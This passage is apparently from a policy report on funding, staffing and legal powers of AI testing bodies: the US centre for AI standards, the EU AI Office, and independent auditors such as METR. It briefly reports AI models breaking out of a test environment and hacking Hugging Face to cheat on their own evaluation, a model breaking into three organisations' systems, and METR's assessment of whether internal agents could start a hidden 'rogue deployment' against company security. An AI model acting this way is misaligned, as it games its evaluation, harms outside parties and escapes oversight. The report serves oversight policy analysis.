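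The centre received $10 million in each financial year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A November Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), gives the same figure. The Institute for Progress puts the operating budget at $15 million.

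Both figures are correct. The $15 million figure includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, which the centre is spending over two years. The loan is older than the centre's present mandate and had a narrower purpose, but the Institute for Progress counts it because it pays for the same kind of work, such as building evaluation tools and testing models. So $15 million is the better guide to what the centre could do in 2026, and $10 million to what it can expect from year to year.

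The $10 million is a maximum, and Congress guaranteed no minimum for the centre, which tests frontier models. Federal Budget IQ, a service that tracks federal spending, quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law. The statement sets aside "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST, but only "up to" $10 million of that for the centre.

The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including overheads, on a salary of about $195,000. At that rate, $15 million pays for about 43 people and leaves nothing for computing. Anthropic's average cost per employee is three to four times as high.

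### What the centre produced

The centre's best-known public reports were about Chinese models. Budd (2026), a letter to the White House from Republican senator Ted Budd, cites two of them. On 30 September 2025 NIST announced an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, under a headline about their "shortcomings and risks", and on 1 May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Budd credits the centre with exposing significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models, so that businesses could avoid building on them.

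A small public body can do this work well. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so the centre needed no company's permission to test them, and an American business choosing a model has little chance of running the same tests itself. But the centre belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American industry, and the administration wants it to help secure American "dominance" over foreign competitors. Its verdicts on Chinese models are therefore more convincing when others test the same models, as the British institute did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

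The centre depends on agreements with American developers to test their models. After its joint tests with the British institute in 2024, it had testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. There is much less public evidence of what it learned from such tests. Transformer compared the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and that Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The centre may have found some that were left out, because developers decide what goes into these documents. But a gap would not be surprising, since the British institute has more than three times the staff.

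### From April to November 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of its antipathy towards Anthropic, according to Transformer. Chris Fall replaced him. Around the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The invitation became public only in October, when the news site The Information reported it and Reuters repeated the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

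In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave other agencies a large part in testing. According to Budd, it required the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre, and that month the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

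There is good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of what a model can break into could help attackers. The British institute also withholds part of its work. Budd accepted the security concerns, but on 26 June he asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible, because outside researchers build on its findings. The administration had evidently seen the value of publication too, since its budget request in April included money for "publishing of evaluations of frontier models".

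The centre also had little say when the Commerce Department, its parent, imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. Fall was reportedly briefed on what Mythos could do, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before it went offline. Transformer reports that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision, and that the centre's tests hardly affected it.

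Fall resigned after about three months. The resignation was confirmed on Monday 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. In August, members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped.

On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

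### What a law would change

The White House could have removed Burns or stopped the reports just as easily if the centre had been as well funded as the British institute.

A statute might have helped, depending on its terms. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish a centre of this kind in law. The committee's page on *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the bill's supporters, but the bill did not become law. The current attempt is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, introduced in June 2026 by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Its main text is in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

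The bill would address one of the problems of 2026 by requiring the White House to include the centre's director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council. An administration could still ignore the director's advice on a case like Mythos.

The bill would do less about publication. It lets the director decide whether to publish an evaluation, which is better than leaving the choice to the White House. However, the commerce secretary appoints the director through the head of NIST, and the bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. It would not have made it harder to remove Burns after four days, and a secretary who disliked a director's decision to publish could replace the director.

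The bill would not give the centre any power over developers either. Testing would stay voluntary, and the director would have no authority to make or enforce rules. The centre could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no government in the United States could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. The law would expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed it at the end of 2026, it would lapse a few months into the last of the six financial years for which it authorises money.

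A testing body can be heard without a legal basis. The British institute has none, yet its directors' letter of November 2026 reached a Prime Minister who wanted the advice and was willing to make it public. But without a law, a testing body depends on having ministers who want its advice and are willing to publish it, and in Washington the centre was redirected within a few months without a vote in Congress.

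### What a stronger centre would cost

The three main proposals come from Congress, the Institute for Progress and the Federation of American Scientists. The Institute for Progress estimates the cost of two versions of the centre, one limited and one able to carry out everything in the AI Action Plan. The Federation's proposal, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, is a policy memo whose figures date from mid-2025.

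| | H.R. 9363 | Institute for Progress, limited | Institute for Progress, full | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $20 million | $26 million | At least $84 million | $67–155 million |
| Set-up cost | None | None | None | $155–275 million |
| Staff | Ordinary staff as needed, plus up to 15 specially paid experts | Small teams for core tests and standards | Larger teams for every task | 80–150 technical staff, plus others |
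| Compute | No specific provision | 8 percent of staff and overhead costs | 8 percent of staff and overhead costs | A highly secure cluster, plus time on Energy Department computers |
| Main tasks | Voluntary tests, foreign models, support for standards, tracking of trends | Basic tests and standards, a clearer view of the main risks | Frequent tests, intelligence work, standards, links with industry | Tests, emergency warnings to the President, safety research |

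According to Transformer, the $20 million in H.R. 9363 is the most that House rules allowed, because bills may not authorise more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The figure does not come from an estimate of what the work costs. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes him giving a different reason for the amount, that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needed.

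On the Institute for Progress's assumptions about pay and overheads, $20 million would support about 44 people and leave roughly $1.4 million for computing. Meanwhile, members added to the centre's duties at the June session, according to the House Science Committee's record. The new duties cover standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and assessments of AI that does AI research. Obernolte's proposal to let the centre hire enough technical experts for its mission was withdrawn, as was the proposal for more money.

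The full version from the Institute for Progress includes $3.5 million to bring AI experts into government, $24.6 million to develop tests and standards, $13.7 million to run tests and follow AI progress, and $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries. These come to $52 million, enough for about 150 people at $350,000 each. Managers, support staff, outside contracts, computing and other overheads bring the total to $84 million.

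Computing gets only about $5.7 million of this, which looks low. If tests of hacking skill grew to a billion tokens per run, testing ten models a year would cost about $4.5 million in that field alone, at the prices in the previous section. The think tank also expects a finished set of tests to last many years before it needs major changes, so that staff can move from building tests to running them. But the British institute has to keep replacing tests that models have outgrown, so a centre that followed this plan would probably need more money for new tests than the plan allows. It is therefore fair to describe the budget as "at least $84 million".

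The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its testing centre the same share of government spending as Britain gives its own. This is a weak argument for a bigger budget, because the two bodies test many of the same models and testing a model does not cost more in a country with a larger government.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo is the only one of the three to budget for a secure data centre. For some tests, the centre would have to keep a copy of a model's weights (its trained parameters), which foreign intelligence services would try to steal. Tests of nuclear knowledge would also put secret weapons data on the same machines. The memo therefore proposes a facility that has no connection to outside networks and can resist attacks by other states. It says that no existing data centre or AI company is secure enough.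 Less sensitive tests would run on the Energy Department's computers.

The memo suggests 128 to 512 chips for the secure facility, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 405B model. The New Carlisle site cost about $50,000 for each H100 chip's worth of computing power, buildings included. At that price, 512 chips would cost about $26 million, a small part of the $155–275 million for setting up the centre. Most of the rest presumably pays for security. The government could then examine a model on its own chips instead of sending questions to a company's servers, but only if the developer agreed to hand over the weights. The memo suggests that the White House study whether the centre needs legal powers to obtain access.

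A government could fund the centre and the secure facility in stages. The limited centre, at $26 million, would give officials regular tests of the main dangers. The full centre, at $84 million, would add staff to follow foreign AI programmes and answer more requests from other departments. The secure facility makes sense only once developers are willing, or obliged, to hand over their weights, but waiting until then to start building it could cause a delay of more than a year.

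### Where the money stands

The administration asked for more than H.R. 9363 would authorise. Its April 2026 budget request for 2027 would raise the centre's funding to $27 million, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, apparently because it counts the whole $17 million increase for AI at NIST, about $1 million of which is a general adjustment. The request would also fund 34 new AI posts. It is close to the think tank's limited version, and officials prepared it before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that alarmed Washington that spring.

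This increase is part of a request that would cut NIST's total budget by more than half. Much of the cut comes from ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added, but excluding them, the budget would still fall by 28 percent. NIST houses the centre, employs its managers and supports its standards work.

A law like H.R. 9363 only authorises spending, so Congress must also pass a separate appropriation to provide the money. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favoured a higher amount and promised to settle the figure before the bill went further. At a hearing on 22 July, Obernolte was still arguing for about $100 million a year.

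The appropriation is moving more slowly. The House Appropriations Committee passed its bill for the Commerce Department on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, as AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports. The bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, 14 percent less than in 2026, so any increase for the centre would have to come out of other research. The financial year began on 1 October, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its version on 12 November, the date on its draft.

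The administration could find some money without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress notes that NIST's leaders have wide discretion over most of a $1.1 billion research account, and that other departments could pay the centre for tests. The institute and the Federation of American Scientists also suggest a NIST foundation that could accept private donations. That would be a risky way to fund a testing body, because AI companies would be among the most likely donors, and a centre that came to rely on them would find it harder to publish bad news about their models.

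### Closeness to the White House

Some people have told the Associated Press, or argued publicly, that the centre's closer ties to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos decision supports them, since the centre ran its tests in the Commerce Department while the people with influence over the decision argued elsewhere. Kratsios, one of the two officials its staff would report to, told Congress in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". Even the Federation of American Scientists, which wants a stronger and more permanent body, proposes that the body's director should advise the President directly.

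The centre's closeness to the White House has so far brought it little money. Kratsios's office has a budget of about $8 million, less than the centre's, and cannot pay for the centre to expand. In November, seven months after Lutnick's reported invitation to the two White House officials, the centre's allocation was still $10 million. A testing body can have influence in government and still publish, as the British institute did while its chief technology officer also served as the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

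Critics in the Associated Press report worry that political control could let officials alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, though they cite no case in which this has happened. A government could also use a testing body against a company it dislikes. It could order a long investigation of that company's model and a quick one of a rival's, or release only the results that suited it. Burns's dismissal suggests that hostility to a particular company can already affect who runs the centre. The 2027 budget request includes $5 million for research and evaluations that promote AI which protects "free speech and American values". Whether a model has American values is much more open to political judgement than whether it can break into a network, which testers can settle by experiment.

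A stronger centre would make such misuse more effective. If it had the secure facility described in the memo, it would hold copies of companies' most valuable property, and a warning from its director could strongly influence the President and investors. But keeping the centre weak offers little protection. The government restricted Anthropic's models at a time when its own testers had little influence, and a public technical assessment might have made an arbitrary decision harder to defend.

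H.R. 9363 would require a yearly report to two congressional committees, and the Federation of American Scientists wants Congress's auditors to review the centre after three years. Both would help Congress judge how the centre was run, but outsiders could check a disputed test only if the centre published its methods and results.

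## The EU AI Office: staff and contracts backed by legal powers

The EU AI Office supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to fine companies that refuse. The British and American testing bodies have none of these powers. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which formally holds them.

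### The powers

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Foreign companies that offer models in the EU have the same duties. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

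Four articles of the Act contain the main powers.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so, and demand the necessary access | None |
| 93 | Require a company to comply with the Act, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
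| 101 | Impose fines | None |

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, its maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion. A company can also be fined for ignoring a request, giving inaccurate information or refusing access to a model (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

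*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets detailed rules on the Commission's access to AI models. The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system's internal state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging, so the company cannot see what the testers try. In Britain, however, the developer chooses which version of a model to share and on what terms.

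In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company has broken the Act.

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule despite a political shift towards looser AI rules. The Commission began to ease the AI Act in November 2025, and the resulting law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028. The EU would have to pass another law to remove the Office's powers, whereas the White House redirected the American centre in a few months without legislation.

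### The first requests

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions.

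The office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from that summer. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on their own evaluation. In the other, one of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations. The developers had volunteered some documents beforehand, but the office did not think these were enough, according to the Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

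The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether each case had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their safety and security practices. The British institute could only ask companies to provide such information voluntarily. The Commission has not published the answers, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much it learned.

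### Staff and pay

The office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge (reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). She said most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That means at least 20 or so technical people, compared with more than 100 at the British institute. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models.

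In addition to its work on frontier models, the office enforces the rules for AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines.

The Commission's budget department calculates an average yearly cost for each type of employee, including buildings, IT and social contributions. The *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on the cost of supervising online platforms gives the 2025 averages as €237,657 for an official or temporary agent, €132,180 for an expert on loan from a national government, and €126,839 for a contract agent, who has less job security. At these averages, a safety unit of 40 people costs between €5 million and €10 million a year. Anthropic's average cost per employee is nearly five times that of a Commission official and eight or nine times that of a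 contract agent.

Both pay and citizenship rules make hiring harder. Commission staff must normally be EU citizens, which excludes many people who have worked on frontier models in California and London. The Commission announced the post of lead scientific adviser when it launched the office in 2024, but filled it only in the summer of 2026, with Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports both the appointment and the start of enforcement.

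The platform supervisors, who work in the same department as the AI Office, had similar trouble although they had the money. They recruited 80 people in 2025, but later in the year than planned. The AI Office would therefore need time to hire more staff even if its budget grew.

### The scientific panel and outside contracts

The office has two outside sources of expertise. One is a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. They advise on how to classify and evaluate models, and they can send the office a "qualified alert" when they suspect a model poses a serious risk to the EU. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience and had to be independent of any AI developer, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts AI scientific panel*.

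The panel partly gets around the citizenship rule. Ten of the members listed on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page come from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. They include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. But most members work at universities and advise the office alongside their main jobs, so they can tell it what to look for but cannot replace full-time staff who run tests every week.

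The panel also started late. In July 2025 the Commission was counting on the panel's alerts to help monitor models during the year before enforcement began (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). But it did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, so the panel could not send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

The Commission can also buy outside help. In July 2025 it invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety worth about €9 million in total. Five of the six lots covered types of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; manipulation; and wider harms to society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. The contractors are to model the risks, build tests and monitor new developments. The British institute spends £60 million a year, so the whole tender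 is worth less than two months of its spending, and the money is spread across more fields than one small team could cover.

Contracts can bring in specialists who would never take a Commission job, and contractors can start sooner than new civil servants. But Whittlestone and Clark's warning applies here: if contractors both build the tests and interpret the results, the knowledge leaves with them when the contract ends.

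For a compulsory evaluation, the Commission can appoint panel members directly, choose from a standing list after an open call, or run a procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with the developer, and whether the two have had a contract in the previous 12 months. This could complicate selection, because many people with experience testing frontier models gained it by working with the companies that make them. The rules do not automatically bar an expert with such ties, but the developer can object.

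The office is also considering evaluators who would work inside a company for a long period with access like an employee's. In November 2026 it invited experts to a workshop on the idea, to be held in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what qualifications the evaluators should have, what they should see, and when a company could redact their findings.

### A hypothetical request for access

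Suppose a developer releases a model while using a stronger version internally, and panel members suspect that the released model could attack power grids. No such case has arisen, but the Act and the July 2026 rules make it possible to trace how one would proceed from the alert to a decision.

The panel would first need evidence for its alert. Its members could test the released model as customers and read the developer's published safety reports. Someone inside the company might also send a tip through the office's whistleblower tool. Without one, the panel might never hear of the internal version. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

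The office would probably then ask the developer for its test results and incident records, which might run to thousands of pages. The case could stall here if the office lacks engineers, because lawyers could confirm that the company had answered every question without noticing that the tests stopped too early. The British institute found that a model given too few tokens looks much less capable than it is, so a developer could truthfully report a misleadingly low score.

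If the documents were not enough, the Commission could adopt a decision demanding access. The decision must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Officials who did not understand the system might ask only for the ordinary customer interface, where safeguards could hide what the model can do. Or they might ask for everything the company has, which would let its lawyers argue that the demand was excessive. Drafting the decision well may take only a few people, but they need nearly the same skills as the developer's engineers.

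Testing through an interface would require little computing power from the office, because the model runs on the developer's machines. The Commission can specify how fast those machines must respond and how many queries they must handle. The rules do not settle who pays, but at the prices the British institute reports, a full set of cyber tests would cost far less than the safety unit's staff. The office would need its own secure computers only if it wanted to keep and run a copy of the weights instead of testing on the developer's infrastructure. The EU's public supercomputers serve mainly researchers and would not be an obvious place to store the weights, a company's most valuable secret.

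People would have to design the tests, watch for cheating and work out what the results mean. Testing a model on a power grid attack would require a realistic simulated network and experts who know industrial control systems. If the office had not built or ordered such a network beforehand, it could wait months for a contractor while the model stayed on sale. The EU could save time if Britain agreed to share its private test tasks.

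If the evaluation confirmed the danger, the Commission could require safeguards or restrict the model under Article 93. If it proposed a fine, it would have to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which could be 50 pages plus annexes. Somebody would have to check the reply's technical arguments, and the company could then go to court.

The Commission's record with online platforms suggests that a fine could take years. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, the first fine under the EU's platform law. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. To act against a dangerous model, the office would therefore depend on its urgent powers, and it would need convincing technical evidence within days or weeks to use them.

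### Charging companies for their own supervision

The EU already has a way to fund supervision without drawing on its general budget. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms, the Commission charges the largest platforms and search engines a yearly fee and reserves the money for supervising them.

To calculate the fee, the Commission estimates what supervision will cost the following year, divides that sum by the number of services, and adjusts each service's share for its average monthly users in the EU, according to the fee regulation published by Eurlexa. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income from the previous year, according to the European Commission's 2023 explanation of the fee. Meta estimated its 2024 fee at €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

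The work that these fees cover cost €42.56 million in 2025. About half of that paid for the equivalent of 138 full-time staff, a team about as large as the entire AI Office. Two-thirds of the staff were contract agents. The rest of the money went mostly to IT, contractors and support from other EU bodies. With this money, the Commission sent more than 80 requests for information that year and opened four formal proceedings.

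#### The court case

Meta and TikTok challenged their first fees, for 2023, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them. The Commission had counted users with a method that relied on data from outside firms, and had attached that method to its decisions on individual fees. The court held that the method was an essential part of the calculation, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a kind of general rule that the European Parliament and national governments can block.

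The companies still had to pay the fee. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) press release, the judges found no error in that obligation. They kept the annulled decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission could correct the procedure. The Commission could do this by amending its existing fee regulation, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

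The Commission appealed in both cases instead, as MLex reported in *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026). A judgment is not final while under appeal, so the appeals also postponed the 12-month deadline. By March 2026 Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the adult site Stripchat had brought new cases. According to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026), they object to how the Commission counts users and to its use of profits from the whole corporate group.

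#### Would a fee suit AI developers?

The AI Act has no supervisory fee, so the EU would have to legislate for one. A fee based on expected costs would suit AI well because it would rise as models improve and supervision gets more expensive, unlike the British institute's frozen budget. Developers cause these costs and could easily afford the fee. A compulsory fee is also safer for a testing body than the donations suggested for the American centre, because developers could not withdraw the money if they disliked a finding.

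The DSA's formula would work poorly for AI, however. Its ceiling is based on net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more than they earned in the third quarter of 2026. If that continued over a full year, they would be exempt, and profitable companies such as Google would have to pay for the supervision of their rivals. User numbers are also a poor guide to how much work supervision takes. A model shared with a few dozen security firms may need closer examination than a chatbot with a hundred million users.

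Turnover would be a better basis. If OpenAI and Anthropic continued to earn revenue at their third-quarter rate for a year, a charge of 0.05 percent of turnover would raise about $54 million from those two companies, roughly what the platform team costs. But for a company like Google, which puts AI into its search engine and office software, the EU would have to decide how much turnover counts as AI revenue. Companies could challenge that decision in court, as the dispute over group profits shows.

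A flat charge for each model classed as posing systemic risk would be simpler, but it would give developers a reason to present several models as versions of one. The best option might be a fixed charge per developer of such models plus a share based on turnover, with an exemption for small firms. Whatever the formula, the EU should put it in the law itself or in a delegated act from the beginning.

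The Commission has shown little sign of wanting such a fee. It had no plans to introduce one even under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the biggest technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*. A new charge on mostly American AI developers would also be hard to pass while the EU is trying to lighten its AI rules. The platform team's experience also shows that a fee would not solve the recruitment problem.

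### Whether powers or skills should come first

One view is that spending on supervision achieves little until the law can compel companies to cooperate. The EU's experience in spring 2026 supports this view. OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the Commission would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that Europe's regulators depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

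But Britain had no such powers either, and it had already tested two versions of Mythos. Anthropic may have had several reasons to treat the British institute and the AI Office differently, including the prospect of European fines. One likely reason is that the institute could offer skilled testing in return, which the AI Office could not match. This supports the opposite view, that legal powers such as a right to inspect weights are of little use to an office without staff who are free and able to use them.

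Compulsion may also make companies more guarded, as defenders of Britain's voluntary approach argue. The law firm WSGR advises developers to prepare for the office's requests by setting clear internal responsibility, legal review and accuracy checks. Such preparation is sensible, and accurate answers help the regulator too, but it leaves little room for an engineer to mention a worrying result informally.

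The events of autumn 2026 are the better evidence for legal powers. When the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic proved inadequate, the office could demand more and penalize a refusal. The British institute could only have accepted what it received or complained in public. Legal powers matter most when a company has something to hide and no longer cooperates willingly, and spending more on staff cannot replace them.

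The EU now has the legal powers, so it should spend any additional money on technical staff and on tests prepared in advance. Doubling the safety unit would cost €5 million to €10 million a year, about 1 percent or less of the largest fine OpenAI could face. Britain has the skilled staff but lacks the legal powers, and a modest power to demand documents and models would probably help it more than hiring another fifty researchers.

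The EU's powers may have a gap, however, that more money and staff would not fix. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the office therefore has no power over such tests. But the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to address risks that arise from development as well as from sale and use, and the exemption is harder to invoke for a model that is already on sale. If a court accepted the lawyers' reading, though, the office would have no clear right to examine a model that a company kept for its own use.

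## Independent auditors: who pays them and how that affects their findings

The best-known independent auditor of frontier developers is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The EU has the legal power to send outside experts into a company but has not yet used it, so auditors currently work only where a developer lets them in. A government that wants more audits has to decide who chooses the auditors and who pays them. A field experiment on factory pollution in India suggests that these arrangements strongly affect what auditors report.

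### What an audit would check

An auditor of an AI developer compares the company's claims about its models with evidence that only the company has, much as an accountant compares a company's accounts with its receipts and bank statements. The access auditors need depends on which claim they are checking.

| Claim to check | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| A model lacks a dangerous ability | The model itself, with its safeguards off, and enough computing time |
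| AI agents inside the company are under control | Monitoring records, the models' written reasoning, permission to test the monitoring |
| AI is not speeding up the company's research dangerously | Internal test results, figures on compute and staff, interviews |
| The company follows its own safety framework | Records of decisions and incidents, and staff who can speak freely |

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very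 robust against the companies' security measures.

Reviewing a company's own safety report is a smaller job. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a survey about how people inside the company used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development. In a review published that May, METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. The survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence from after the model's release. Anthropic planned to revise the report after the review.

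### The conflict of interest

In most industries the company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. An auditor who wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to be lenient, and a company can look for one who is. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no audit market in which companies do not hire their own auditors. They cite research that compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

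METR accepts no cash from AI developers, but it still has a conflict of interest because it needs their permission to do its work. It openly acknowledges the effect. In its pilot with four developers, METR let any company withdraw silently until the company approved the release of its confidential information. It contested only the redactions it considered most important and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices is defensible, but an auditor with a guaranteed right of access would have had less reason to make them.

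Paying METR's salaries from public funds would not remove this dependence, because the companies would still control access.

### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with a high potential for pollution. Each plant in a later study hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and send a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

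As safeguards, the court required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, let it strike off firms that filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

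Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They chose about half at random for the new system, which covered the audits for 2009 and 2010, and the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. Random assignment: the researchers assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to accept that firm.
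2. Fixed pay: a central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees whatever the findings, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Re-checks: staff from engineering colleges visited the plants unannounced and repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically within ten days or so.
4. Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

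Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges measure pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, so they could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

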